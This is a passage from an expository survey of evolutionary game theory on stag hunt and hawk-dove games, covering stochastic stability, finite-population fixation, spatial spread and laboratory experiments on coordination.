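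When everyone has the same sample size, the slope has a single peak, and the interior equilibrium is close enough to it that the slope there is above 1. Mixing small and large samples gives the slope two peaks. Between them the slope can be below 1, and an equilibrium where it is below 1 is stable. In the example, the slope at 9/11 is 0.9.

The mixture stays stable with two villages, where the replicator equation has no stable mixture. Here newcomers replace a constant fraction of each village, whatever its share, which pulls the share back towards the newcomers' choices. With the numbers above, the eigenvalues are −0.1 and −1.9. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that in symmetric coordination games, the one-population and two-population models always have matching stable states.

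A stable mixture needs the right combination of payoffs and information. Arigapudi and colleagues study populations in which everyone's sample is so small that a newcomer who sees the risk-dominant action even once chooses it. This holds if every sample is smaller than 1 plus the ratio of the larger deviation loss to the smaller. That ratio is 2 in the running game, so samples of two qualify. Arigapudi and colleagues prove that a stable mixture exists if some fraction of these people get much larger samples, but they don't prove that this fraction is large.

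Suppose a share α of newcomers see two people and the rest know the true shares. In the running game, the stable mixture is then at x = (1 − α)/α, which lies between 2/3 and 1 only if α is between 0.5 and 0.6. Below that range all-stag is stable again, and above it hare takes over from every mixed state. In the easy game, newcomers who see two people hunt stag if at least one of the two does. With α = 0.55, the stable mixture has only 18 per cent stag hunters, and all-hare is unstable.

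Mismatches can be much more common when the two sides prefer different outcomes, as in the battle of the sexes. In an example from Arigapudi and colleagues, each side values its preferred outcome 20 times as much as the other. Half the people on each side sample three opponents and half sample 1,000. In the stable state, 77 per cent of each side play their preferred action, and 65 per cent of pairs fail to coordinate. If enough people, but not all, sample only one opponent, almost every starting state can lead to such a mixture. That cannot happen in a symmetric stag hunt, where the risk-dominant equilibrium is always stable unless everyone samples only one opponent.

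Arigapudi and colleagues argue that people may keep relying on small samples even when this lowers their payoffs, because markets such as housing constantly receive first-time buyers and sellers, for whom information is costly, and because people tend to trust small samples too much. They also cite wholesale used-car auctions, where bargaining failed about 35 per cent of the time when the highest bid was below the seller's reserve price, and a study of Dutch house sales, which found that many sellers set list prices that looked too low to maximise their profit. Both findings are consistent with the model, but neither tests it. Bargaining can also fail because people don't know what the other side is willing to pay, and the Dutch data do not separate experienced sellers from inexperienced ones.

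## Random mistakes, finite populations and spread through space

Under replicator dynamics, the starting state determines the outcome because nothing in the equation can push a population across the stag threshold. Real populations suffer shocks, and some theorists have added shocks to the model, hoping that the starting state would stop mattering.

### Counting mistakes

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proposed in 1990 that evolutionary models should include persistent random disturbances. They called a state stochastically stable if the fraction of time the population spends there stays above zero as the disturbances become vanishingly rare. Two papers in the same 1993 issue of *Econometrica* used this idea to choose between equilibria. In *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob), the action that currently pays more gains followers. In *The Evolution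 of Conventions* (Young), players choose the best reply to an incomplete record of past play. In both models, players occasionally make mistakes.

Suppose 30 hunters play the running game. In each period, every hunter chooses the best reply to what the other 29 did in the previous period, except that with probability ε he takes the other action by mistake.

1. Without mistakes, a population with 21 or more stag hunters goes to all-stag, and one with 20 or fewer goes to all-hare.
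2. With mistakes, any state can follow any other. The population never settles for good, and in the long run it spends a definite fraction of its time in each state, wherever it started.
3. To leave all-hare, at least 21 hunters must try stag in the same period. When ε is small, the probability of this is about 14 million × ε²¹.
4. To leave all-stag, only 10 hunters must try hare, which has a probability of about 30 million × ε¹⁰.
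5. In the long run the population must leave each equilibrium as often as it returns, so it spends about 2/ε¹¹ times as long at hare as at stag. This ratio grows without limit as ε falls, so all-hare is stochastically stable.

In the easy game, leaving all-hare takes 8 mistakes and leaving all-stag takes 23, so all-stag is stochastically stable. With N hunters, these numbers are roughly x*N and (1 − x*)N. Rare mistakes therefore favour hare when x* is above 1/2 and stag when it is below, which is also the test for risk dominance.

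### How long it takes

If ε is 0.1 in the running game, 30 hunters who start at all-stag stay there for about 2,200 periods on average. Once at all-hare, they stay for about 170 trillion. If ε is 0.01, even the move from stag to hare takes about 4 trillion periods. With 300 hunters and ε at 0.1, 100 must make the same mistake at once to leave all-stag, which takes more than 10²⁷ periods.

A population that starts at all-stag may thus stay there longer than anyone could observe, even though all-hare is the only stochastically stable state. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends a larger share of its time at all-hare in the long run, but it takes longer to get there from all-stag.

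Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the wait can be short if people interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 30 hunters stand in a ring and each plays the running game with the person on either side. A hunter with one neighbour of each type expects 2.5 from stag and 3 from hare, so he chooses hare if even one neighbour hunts hare.

When one hunter on an all-stag ring tries hare by mistake, both his neighbours switch to hare in the next period, and their outer neighbours switch in the period after. Because everyone revises at once, the first hunter goes back to stag when his neighbours switch, so hare spreads round the ring through every second hunter. A second mistake, by a hunter in one of the gaps, then leads the rest to switch too. If ε is 0.01, the whole change typically takes a few dozen periods instead of 4 trillion.

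All-hare is much harder to leave. Two neighbouring hare hunters switch only by mistake, since each has a hare hunter beside him, and breaking up every such pair takes at least 15 mistakes. In the easy game the roles reverse, and one neighbour who hunts stag is enough to make stag the better choice.

Ellison's result also covers larger neighbourhoods. A hunter at the edge of a patch playing the risk-dominant action has about half his neighbours in the patch, so that action is better for him and the patch grows. A larger ring has more places where a patch can start, and the wait for the risk-dominant action to take over does not grow with the number of hunters.

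### Are mistakes equally likely everywhere?

The count of mistakes determines the outcome only if a mistake is about as likely at stag as at hare. Bergin and Lipman (1996) object in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that nobody has justified this assumption. If mistakes are experiments, people at stag already get the highest payoff in the game and have little reason to try anything else, while people stuck at hare might experiment in the hope of escaping.

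Their example is a stag hunt with R = 8, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 6, so x* = 3/5 and hare is risk dominant. Mistakes have probability ε in the states that lead to hare and ε^α in those that lead to stag. In a large population, stag is stochastically stable if α exceeds 3/2. In the running game, leaving hare takes twice as many mistakes as leaving stag, so α must exceed 2.

Bergin and Lipman then prove that, for any adjustment process with finitely many states, we can bring the population as close as we like to any long-run distribution that the process allows without mistakes. We do this by choosing small mistake rates that can differ between states, and it works however mistakes affect the process. In a stag hunt, these distributions include dividing time between all-stag and all-hare in any proportion.

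Unequal mistake rates can change which equilibrium is selected in the limit only if mistakes at one equilibrium become rare faster than those at the other. If mistakes at stag stay a thousand times rarer than at hare as both become rare, the limit is still all-hare. But the limit can be far from anything observable. With 30 hunters in the running game, a thousandfold difference keeps the population at stag most of the time unless mistakes at hare are rarer than about one in 500, in which case hare prevails.

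Mistake rates may vary because people make a mistake less often when it loses them more payoff. Staudigl (2012), in *Stochastic stability in asymmetric binary choice coordination games*, describes the three usual models of mistakes. In the first, all mistakes are equally likely. In the logit model, a mistake that loses π has a probability of about e^(−π/η), where η is the level of noise. In the probit model, the probability is about e^(−π²/2η). We can give each mistake a weight, which is 1, π or π²/2 in the three models, and add up the weights of the mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium. The population leaves the equilibrium with the higher total less often. The table gives these totals for the running game, divided by the number of hunters, in a large population where one hunter revises at a time.

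| Model of mistakes | Cost of leaving all-hare | Cost of leaving all-stag |
|---|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Logit | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Probit | 0.44 | 0.06 |

All three models select hare, and its relative advantage over stag is larger when costly mistakes are rarer. The first mistake at hare loses 2, and the losses from later mistakes shrink gradually to zero at the threshold. At stag the losses start at 1. In any symmetric stag hunt, the equilibrium with the larger deviation loss is therefore harder to leave under every rule that makes a mistake's probability depend only on what it loses. Bergin and Lipman's objection is strongest when people's willingness to experiment depends on how well they are doing, because the level of payoffs then affects mistakes in a way that deviation losses do not capture.

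Staudigl studies games between two populations, which can have different stakes. He concludes from the earlier literature that these methods will not produce a robust theory of equilibrium selection, and recommends working out which equilibrium is selected for whole families of learning rules.

### Hunters who like or dislike risk

Hunters may also choose according to something other than expected payoff. In Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, a hunter who faces an uncertain payoff v values it at

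$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln E\big[e^{\beta v}\big] ,$$

where E is the average over the partners he might meet. A positive β gives extra weight to good outcomes, a negative β gives extra weight to bad ones, and as β approaches zero the value becomes the ordinary expected payoff. The share of stag hunters at which a hunter is indifferent is now

$$x_\beta = \frac{e^{\beta P}-e^{\beta S}}{(e^{\beta R}-e^{\beta T})+(e^{\beta P}-e^{\beta S})} .$$

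If all mistakes are equally likely and the population is large enough, all-stag is stochastically stable when x_β is below 1/2, and all-hare is stochastically stable when x_β is above 1/2.

In the running game, stag wins if β is above about 0.20. A hunter with that β values an even chance of 5 or nothing the same as a certain 3.10, although the gamble's expected value is 2.50. With logit mistakes, the hunters must like risk more, and β must be above about 0.30. In the easy game, stag wins unless β is below about −0.38. A hunter with a β of −0.38 values the same gamble at only 1.45.

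Mohammadi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds whenever one equilibrium is payoff dominant and the other is the maximin choice. Hunters who like risk enough select the first, and hunters who dislike it enough select the second. If one equilibrium has both properties, it is selected for every β. In a stag hunt, this can happen only if a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter gets no more than the stag hunter (T ≤ S), which rules out the running game and the easy game.

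The result is still a form of risk dominance, because valuing gambles in this way is equivalent to replacing each payoff v with a utility that depends on e^(βv), and x_β is the ordinary stag threshold for those utilities. The square-root utilities that made hare risk dominant in the easy game had the same kind of effect.

### When luck decides whom to copy

Mailath and colleagues compare the average payoffs that the two actions would earn against the whole population. Miękisz contrasts this with a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, in which each person plays only one randomly chosen partner before the more successful action spreads. In their model, rare mistakes select the payoff-dominant equilibrium if the population is large enough.

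Suppose two of 30 hare hunters in the running game try stag by mistake and happen to meet each other. They earn 5 each, and everyone else earns 2, so stag hunting spreads. With more lucky pairings, it can spread to everybody. To leave all-stag, at least six hunters must try hare, and all six must meet stag hunters. They then average 4, while the other 24 hunters average 3.75. With only five hare hunters, their average can at best equal that of the stag hunters. All-stag is stochastically stable because leaving it takes six mistakes, while leaving all-hare takes two.

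The argument counts only mistakes and ignores how unlikely lucky pairings are, because the probability of a lucky pairing is fixed while the probability of a mistake goes to zero. In a very small population, a single mistake may be enough to leave all-stag. Miękisz proves that hare is stochastically stable if the number of players is below (2R − S − T)/(R − T), which is 6 in the running game. In a population of four, for example, a single hare hunter earns 4 while the three stag hunters average 3.33. The count of mistakes above implies that stag is the only stochastically stable state with 12 or more players.

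Miękisz also shows that for any fixed mistake rate, however low, hare prevails again once the population is large enough. In a large population, many meetings take place each period, so luck largely averages out and the average payoffs come close to those in the model of Mailath and colleagues. If the mistake rate is low and fixed, the prevailing action can therefore change from hare to stag and back to hare as the population grows.

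Playing few games between reproductions can favor hare. In *Altruistic behavior pays, or the importance of fluctuations in evolutionary game theory*, Sánchez, Cuesta and Roca simulate a population of stag and hare hunters with R = 6, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. After every s games, one individual reproduces with probability proportional to its earnings from those games, and its offspring replaces a random member of the population. If s is very large, stag needs an initial share above 1/2 to win. With smaller s it needs a larger share, and with s = 1 and 1,000 individuals, hare won from every mixed starting state they tried.

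The case s = 1 shows why. When two stag hunters meet, one of them reproduces, but in every other pairing a hare hunter reproduces, because a lone stag hunter earns nothing. The newcomer is therefore a stag hunter with probability x², which is less than x. The sizes of R, T and P make no difference, so stag declines in the running game and even in the easy game. In Robson and Vega-Redondo's model, two stag hunters who meet by chance help stag spread because their payoff of 5 raises its average above the hare hunters' 2. Here, earning 5 gives a pair of stag hunters no more chance to reproduce than earning 2 gives a pair of hare hunters, since only the pair that has just played can reproduce.

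### The one-third law

In a finite population, a rare action can spread to everyone by chance alone. Suppose one individual at a time reproduces and its offspring replaces a random member. If payoffs have no effect on who reproduces, each of the N members is equally likely to become the ancestor of the whole population, so a single newcomer's line takes over with probability 1/N. Biologists call this neutral drift. A newcomer has an advantage if its fixation probability, the probability that its line takes over, is higher than 1/N.

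Martin Nowak, Akira Sasaki, Christine Taylor and Drew Fudenberg showed in 2004 that, under weak selection in a large population, a single stag hunter among hare hunters is more likely to take over than a neutral mutant if x*, the share of stag hunters at the mixed equilibrium, is below 1/3. Selection is weak when payoffs have only a slight effect on reproduction. An individual's fitness is then 1 − w + w × payoff, with w close to zero.

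The law comes from adding up the advantage of stag over all the shares that the newcomer's line may pass through. Selection changes the share at a rate proportional to x(1 − x). A line that starts with one individual spends more time at low shares than at high ones, in proportion to 1/x. Multiplying these gives each share a weight of 1 − x, and the advantage of stag at x is proportional to x − x*, so the total is proportional to

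$$\int_0^1 (1-x)(x-x^*)\,dx = \tfrac12\left(\tfrac13-x^*\right) .$$

The table gives the fixation probabilities for 100 hunters and w = 0.001, where neutral drift would give 1 per cent.

| Newcomer | Running game | Easy game |
|---|---|---|
| One stag hunter among hare hunters | 0.950% | 1.015% |
| One hare hunter among stag hunters | 1.002% | 0.922% |

A single stag hunter does better than drift in the easy game, where the threshold is 1/4, and worse in the running game, where it is 2/3. The hare hunter's threshold in the running game is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, which is exactly on the border. He does slightly better than drift only because the population is finite and nobody plays against himself. If x* is between 1/3 and 2/3, a single newcomer of either type does worse than drift in a large population.

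Comparing the two fixation probabilities with each other instead of with 1/N gives a different condition. A line of stag hunters that takes over passes through the same states as a line of hare hunters that takes over, in the opposite direction. The ratio of their fixation probabilities is the product, over all these states, of the chance of gaining a stag hunter divided by the chance of losing one. Each state now has the same weight, so the sign of the comparison depends on

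$$\int_0^1 (x-x^*)\,dx = \tfrac12-x^* .$$

Stag has the higher fixation probability if x* is below 1/2, the same condition that makes stag risk dominant. If new types appear very rarely, the population is nearly always all stag or all hare, and it spends more time at the equilibrium whose action has the higher fixation probability.

This bias towards hare can be small under weak selection. With the numbers in the table, the population in the running game spends about 51 per cent of its time at hare, but with 10,000 hunters and the same w, it spends about 150 times as long at hare as at stag.

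### Fronts that move

Geography can also decide between the equilibria, without any mistakes. Hofbauer considers hunters spread along a line who meet only those nearby and migrate at random. If x is the share of stag hunters at position s, then

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial t} = x(1-x)\big[(R-S-T+P)\,x-(P-S)\big] + d\,\frac{\partial^2 x}{\partial s^2} .$$

The first part is the replicator equation at each place. The second is diffusion, which evens out differences between neighbouring places at a rate set by d.

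Suppose everyone to the left hunts hare and everyone to the right hunts stag. The boundary takes on a fixed shape and moves at a constant speed, which makes it a travelling wave. It moves into the hare region if the replicator term has a positive integral over all x from 0 to 1. That integral is

$$\frac{(R-T)-(P-S)}{12} ,$$

so the equilibrium with the larger deviation loss, the risk-dominant one, advances. In the running game the integral is −1/12 and hare advances. In the easy game it is 1/6 and stag advances. A standard formula for equations of this type gives the speeds, about 0.41√d for hare in the running game and 0.71√d for stag in the easy game.

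In a well-mixed population, the overall share of stag hunters determines which action takes over. When the population is spread along a line and mixes by diffusion, a wide enough patch of the risk-dominant action spreads along the whole line, even if nearly everyone outside the patch takes the other action. A patch that is too narrow disappears because diffusion brings in too many outsiders. In the running game, one wide enough group of hare hunters can therefore displace stag hunters from the entire line.

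When two populations, such as hill and valley hunters, live along the same line, the equilibrium that spreads can depend on each side's stakes. Hofbauer compares these stakes using r, the sum of the valley hunters' two deviation losses divided by the sum of the hill hunters'. The risk-dominant equilibrium advances if r = 1 or if both populations' thresholds are on the same side of 1/2. Otherwise, the direction can depend on r.

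In the game where risk dominance selects hare but the square-root rule selects stag, the hill loses 9 by leaving stag-stag, the valley loses 1, and each loses 3.5 by leaving hare-hare. The hill's threshold is q = 0.28 and the valley's is p ≈ 0.78. When the valley's stakes are tiny compared with the hill's, Hofbauer gives the condition for a stationary front as p = 2q³ − 3q² + 1, and stag advances if p is below this value. For q = 0.28 the value is about 0.81, so stag advances. If the stakes are equal, or the valley's are far larger, hare advances, although both thresholds are the same.

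## What people do in laboratory stag hunts

In a typical stag hunt experiment, between eight and about twenty people play the same game for many rounds. A computer pairs them anew each round, the actions have neutral names such as 1 and 2, and people earn money according to their points. The group is a small version of a well-mixed population, and the share who choose stag in the first round is its starting state. Under replicator dynamics, a group that starts above the stag threshold should end at all-stag, one that starts below it should end at all-hare, and none should stay mixed.

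Cooper, DeJong, Forsythe and Ross published the first of these experiments in 1992. Two players who both chose stag earned 1,000 points each, a player who chose stag alone earned nothing, and hare always earned 800, so stag was the better choice only if the other player was more than 80 per cent likely to choose it. *Coordination in stag hunt games* (Silva, 2024), which pools data from ten experiments, reports that the share choosing stag in this one started below that threshold, at 57 per cent in the first round, and fell to 3 per cent in the last.

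### Three games with the same threshold

Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, kept the threshold at 80 per cent in three games and varied how much a wrong choice cost. Eight groups of eight people played each game for 75 rounds.

| | Large penalty | Medium penalty | Small penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stag hunters (R) | 45 | 45 | 45 |
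| Lone stag hunter (S) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hare against stag (T) | 35 | 40 | 42 |
| Two hare hunters (P) | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Deviation losses at stag and at hare | 10 and 40 | 5 and 20 | 3 and 12 |
| Share choosing stag in round 75 | 5% | 25% | 44% |

The losses from deviating are in the same proportion in all three games, so the replicator equation differs only in speed. Every group started below the threshold, with 63 per cent choosing stag overall, so under the equation all 24 should have moved to hare, fastest where the losses were largest.

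Three groups instead crossed the threshold and ended at all-stag. Most of the others moved towards hare, and almost none can have settled at the mixed equilibrium, where six or seven people in a group of eight would choose stag. In the last round 47 of the 192 people chose stag, including the 24 in the three all-stag groups. The other 21 groups had 23 stag hunters in total, and the spread between groups that Silva reports is consistent with at most one of them having six.

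A smaller penalty gives people less reason to switch from stag to hare. When 63 per cent choose stag, stag earns 8.5 points less than hare on average in the large-penalty game, but only about 2.6 points less in the small-penalty game. This can explain why a group moves to hare more slowly, but not why a group ends with everyone choosing stag.

The games also differ in how safe hare is. A hare hunter gets 35 or 40 in the large-penalty game, but 42 or 12 in the small-penalty game. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* separates the effect of the penalty from the effect of safety, which it measures by the ratio of the two actions' payoff ranges. It finds that people choose hare much more often when hare becomes safer and the penalty stays constant, but that a larger penalty does not change how often they choose each action if the ratio stays constant.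 A larger penalty does make people more likely to choose the best reply and more sensitive to what happened in earlier rounds, as Battalio and his co-authors found.

### The same losses with a different reward

Two other games in Silva's collection come close to directly testing the claim that payoff dominance has no effect on the dynamics. In both, a player who switches alone loses 11 points from stag-stag and 13 from hare-hare, so the games have the same 54 per cent threshold and the same replicator equation. But the stag-stag payoff is only 1 point higher than the hare-hare payoff in the first game and 71 points higher in the second. Four groups of about 16 people played each game for 75 rounds.

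| | Stag-stag pays 1 more | Stag-stag pays 71 more |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing stag in round 1 | 64% | 81% |
| Share choosing stag in round 75 | 50% | 88% |

The reward clearly matters, but the difference was already there in the first round, before anyone had learned anything. Payoff dominance may therefore affect where a group starts, which the replicator equation takes as given. Both averages started above the threshold, but the first average was only ten points above it, so with groups this small, some could easily have started below it by chance.

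In the first game, one group ended with almost everyone choosing hare and one with everyone choosing stag. The other two were about evenly split, which is close to the mixed equilibrium. They may have settled there, or they may have been moving away very slowly. At an even split, choosing hare earns only 1 point more than choosing stag, so people have little reason to switch. The shares in a single round don't show whether the groups had settled.

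Silva proposes an index, relative salience, that takes the size of the reward into account. After rescaling the payoffs so that R = 1 and S = 0, the index is

$$\sigma=\frac{e^{1}/(e^{1}+e^{P})}{e^{P}/(e^{P}+e^{1-T})} .$$

The numerator compares the payoffs of the two pure equilibria, and the denominator compares their deviation losses. Adding the same amount to R and T changes this index but not the threshold. The index predicts individual choices in the ten experiments better than risk dominance does. On average, the share of stag choices stayed above half only in games with an index above about 1.15, and the running game's index is about 1.17. Silva chose this way of combining the two comparisons partly because alternatives fitted these data no better, so new games would be a stronger test.

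### Sixteen games at once

Dal Bó and colleagues first pooled eight earlier studies with 970 subjects. These studies provide little evidence on games that favour stag, because stag was risk dominant in only two of their 18 treatments. Most of the other treatments had thresholds between 67 and 80 per cent.

They therefore ran an experiment in which 70 people played 16 different stag hunts in every round, all on the same screen. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each and two hare hunters 60 each, while T and S varied from game to game. People played 15 rounds and never met the same partner twice. Each table cell gives the game's stag threshold, then the shares of people who chose stag in the first and last rounds.

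| | S = 40 | S = 30 | S = 20 | S = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 85 | 80%: 60 → 50 | 86%: 51 → 21 | 89%: 39 → 11 | 91%: 40 → 9 |
| T = 65 | 44%: 73 → 84 | 55%: 56 → 36 | 62%: 47 → 20 | 67%: 44 → 10 |
| T = 45 | 31%: 84 → 96 | 40%: 74 → 80 | 47%: 59 → 40 | 53%: 43 → 19 |
| T = 25 | 24%: 84 → 97 | 32%: 81 → 96 | 38%: 73 → 91 | 43%: 63 → 57 |

Stag hunting generally becomes more common as the threshold falls, from 9 per cent in the last round at the highest threshold to 97 per cent at the lowest. Risk dominance accounts for much of this. In the last round, a majority chose stag in seven of the eight games where it is risk dominant, which are those with thresholds below 50 per cent, and in none of the games where hare is risk dominant.

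Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that stag being risk dominant is neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. With T = 45 and S = 20 stag is risk dominant, but only 40 per cent chose it in the last round. With T = 85 and S = 40 hare is risk dominant by a wide margin, but 50 per cent chose stag in the last round and 58 per cent over all 15 rounds. Groups also differed widely in the same game. With T = 25 and S = 10, one group went above 90 per cent stag and another fell below 20 per cent.

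Risk aversion does not seem to explain the exceptions. Another 70 people played the same games for lottery tickets, which should make people behave as if they were risk neutral. Their choices in the last round did not differ significantly from those of the people who played for money.

In a 2021 paper in *Games and Economic Behavior*, Dal Bó and colleagues stressed that behaviour varies a lot, even though people choose stag more often when it is risk dominant.

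### Does the starting share predict the outcome?

Unlike risk dominance, the theory of the mixed equilibrium predicts that the outcome depends on where the group starts. The table allows a rough test. The share of stag fell in all seven games where the first-round share was below the threshold, and rose in six of the nine where it was above. The threshold therefore predicts the direction of change in 13 of the 16 games. In the three exceptions, the first-round share was between 1 and 19 points above the threshold.

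The pooled studies give a similar result. In 12 of their 14 combinations of payoffs, the share of stag moved in the predicted direction between the first and eighth rounds. In one of the two exceptions, the share started four points above the threshold and fell. In the other, which had a single group of ten players, it was 90 per cent in both rounds.

That group's game had a threshold of 67 per cent, and its deviation losses were in the same proportion as those of the running game. The same was true of the game with T = 65 and S = 10 in the sixteen-game experiment, where the share playing stag started at 44 per cent and fell to 10. The two experimental games therefore have the same replicator equation apart from speed. Groups that started above the threshold stayed with stag, and groups that started below it moved to hare.

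These comparisons use averages over several groups, some of which may have started on the other side of the threshold. They also cannot easily separate the tipping-point theory from risk dominance. First-round shares are usually somewhat above half, so both theories predict the same direction in most games. The theories' predictions differ when the threshold is between 50 per cent and the starting share, which happened in only three cases. The share fell in two of them, as risk dominance predicts, and stayed at 90 per cent in the third.

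Individual groups provide better evidence that the starting state matters. In the pooled studies, some groups reached 100 per cent stag by the eighth round in games where hare is risk dominant, while others playing the same game reached 0. Averages can hide this. According to Silva's figures, four groups playing different games in an experiment by Paul Straub averaged 48 per cent stag in the last round, but the mean and spread imply that two groups were at 0, one at 90 and one at 100.

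### One game at a time

Dal Bó and colleagues also had new groups play only one of the sixteen games. When all sixteen games were on the screen, only 20 per cent chose stag in the last round of the game with T = 65 and S = 20. When it was the only game, people chose stag more often from the first round, and the share rose to a high level with experience, although hare is risk dominant. The share choosing stag in the game with T = 45 and S = 30 was also higher when it was the only game.

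A possible reason is that a single game is simpler. To test this, Dal Bó and colleagues gave other groups one game with five actions and five pure equilibria, and the pattern was similar to that in the single two-action games. The neighbouring games on the screen seem to matter more. In the first round, people were more likely to choose stag in a game if the games next to it had low thresholds, but the effect on the last round was not statistically significant.

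The same payoffs can lead to different outcomes because people start with different expectations. This is compatible with a tipping point, but it limits what anyone can predict from the payoff table alone.

People also differ in lasting ways. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that people who choose stag in a simple stag hunt are significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where the choice between Trigger and always defecting can itself be a stag hunt. They suggest that uncertainty about what others will do affects some people less than others. In the replicator equation, people differ only in their current action.

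### How common is coordination failure?

Early experiments led many economists to see failure to reach the better equilibrium as normal. In *When and Why?*, a survey of experiments up to 2006, Devetag and Ortmann argue that such failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", both in the laboratory and outside it.

In an early experiment, each person in a group of 14 to 16 chose a number from 1 to 7. They earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. Everyone would get $1.30 if all chose 7, and 70 cents if all chose 1. Choices in these groups quickly fell to 1, since a single low choice reduces what everyone else earns from a high one. But pairs of people who always played each other reached 7.

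Devetag and Ortmann collect many other changes that help:

- **Talking.** In the experiment by Cooper and his co-authors, coordination failure disappeared when both players could send a message before choosing. It remained significant when only one could.
- **A fixed partner.** In an experiment by Kenneth Clark and Martin Sefton, 60 per cent chose stag in the first round when they would keep the same partner, and 30 per cent when partners changed. Nobody had any experience yet, so the difference probably came from hopes of influencing the partner.
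- **Changing payoffs.** Frederick Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio gave groups of eight a new stag hunt in each of 75 rounds. Two stag hunters got 1, a lone one got 0, and hare paid a random amount x between 0 and 1.

The last experiment is Devetag and Ortmann's most striking evidence. The stag threshold equals x, so hare is risk dominant when x is above 0.5. In that range, people chose stag 65 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds and about 90 per cent of the time in the last ten. When x was below 0.5, the share rose from 85 per cent to almost 100. The set-up resembles a global game, for which the theory selects hare when x is above 0.5, but people mostly learned to choose stag.

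Devetag and Ortmann's survey shows that experimenters can produce coordination in many ways, but it does not measure how often the conditions they create occur elsewhere. Devetag and Ortmann complain that the experiments pay little attention to whether the results apply outside the laboratory. Their argument relies on the idea that conditions such as communication and repeated contact are closer to ordinary life than anonymous play with changing partners.

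With anonymous play and changing partners, the early pessimism looks more accurate. Silva's collection includes only games without communication or fixed partners in which stag is not risk dominant. At least half the people chose stag in the first round of 77 per cent of the sessions. By the last round, at least half chose hare in 71 per cent of them, and stag was still at 80 per cent or more in only 18 per cent. (Silva seems to count a session in which people played several games at once as several sessions.)

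### Hawk-dove with one group and with two

Under replicator dynamics, a single population playing hawk-dove should move toward the mixed equilibrium, while two separate populations should move away from it. A single-population experiment can therefore test whether people stay near a mixed equilibrium that is predicted to be stable. Stag hunts can't provide this test because their mixed equilibrium is unstable.

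Daniel Friedman tested this in games of 10 to 16 rounds in *Equilibrium in Evolutionary Games* (1996). Oprea, Henwood and Friedman summarise the results in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (2011). With one population, almost seven eighths of cases came within two players of the mixed equilibrium, but fewer than a third came within one. With two populations, 81 per cent of cases came within two players of the mixture, and only 14 per cent came within one player of a pure equilibrium. In these results, the mixture looked almost as stable with two populations as with one.

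Oprea and colleagues suspected that the sessions were too short. In their own experiment, people could change their action at any moment during two-minute periods and saw their payoff change immediately. Two hawks got nothing, a hawk facing a dove got 15, the dove got 3, and two doves got 9 each. In the mixed equilibrium, two thirds play hawk.

There were eight sessions, seven with 12 people and one with 10. In 10 of each session's 20 periods, everyone played against everyone else. In the other 10, each person played only against the members of the opposite half of the group. Nobody told the players which arrangement was in use, and the screen looked the same in both. The computer assigned everyone's first action at random.

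| At the end of a period | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Share playing hawk, predicted | 67% | 50% |
| Share playing hawk, estimated | 69% | 58% |
| Difference between the two halves, predicted | about 21 points, by chance | 100 points |
| Difference between the two halves, estimated | 23 points | 60 points |

With one population, the share of hawks reached the mixed equilibrium within seconds and stayed close to it. With two populations, one moved towards hawk and the other towards dove, although this left the doves earning much less than the hawks. The populations had not separated completely after two minutes, but the gap was still growing.

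The path they took also fits the two-population theory, under which joint deviations near the mixture should shrink and opposite deviations should grow. Both halves started at about 50 per cent hawk, rose together to about 67 per cent or a little above, and then moved apart. Oprea and colleagues are less sure about the initial jump, which was sharpest in the later periods, when people had learned which side usually won. They think some of it was a "vendetta" in which both sides played hawk until one gave way.

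The random first actions tested whether the starting state matters. The side that had ended the previous period as the hawks won again in 17 of 19 cases when it started above two thirds hawk and the other side started below. When these starting positions were reversed, it won in only 9 of 20. When both sides started above two thirds or both below, the previous winners usually won again, even if they started with the smaller share of hawks. People seem to have remembered who won, and the replicator equation leaves out this kind of memory.

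In the single population, the stable average came mainly from a mixture of people with different habits, not from everyone randomising in the same way. Oprea and colleagues found that many people specialised in one action, as Friedman had found earlier. Only about 60 per cent of people were playing the better-paid action at any moment, because both actions paid nearly the same.

### Two groups that also play among themselves

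In *Equilibrium Selection with Coupled Populations in Hawk-Dove Games*, Benndorf, Martinez-Martinez and Normann (2016) connected the two cases, using the same payoffs with two groups of 12 people. A share κ of each person's payoff came from playing the other group, and the rest from playing their own group. At κ = 0 each group is a separate population, and at κ = 1 people play only against the other group.

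Suppose the first group has slightly too many hawks and the second slightly too few. Meetings within the first group make hawk less attractive there, which reduces the difference. Meetings between the groups make hawk more attractive to the first group, which increases it. The two effects cancel at κ = 1/2, so the mixture should be stable below that. Between 1/2 and 2/3, one group should become all hawks while the other still mixes. Above 2/3, one group should become all hawks and the other all doves.

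The experiment had 144 participants across six sessions, and each session used six values of κ in a different order. Each part lasted three and a half minutes. The table shows the difference between the two groups' shares of hawks in the last minute.

| κ | Predicted difference | Observed difference in the six sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.2 and 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 13 points |
| 0.6 | 83 points | 65, 37 and 31 points in three sessions, about 15 in the others |
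| 0.8 | 100 points | 70 to 95 points in five sessions, 45 in one |
| 1 | 100 points | 93 points on average |

The mixture therefore lost stability roughly where the replicator equation predicts. The separation at κ = 0.6 was much weaker than predicted, which may be partly because the mixture is only slightly unstable there, so deviations grow slowly. The mixtures also contained somewhat fewer hawks than predicted.

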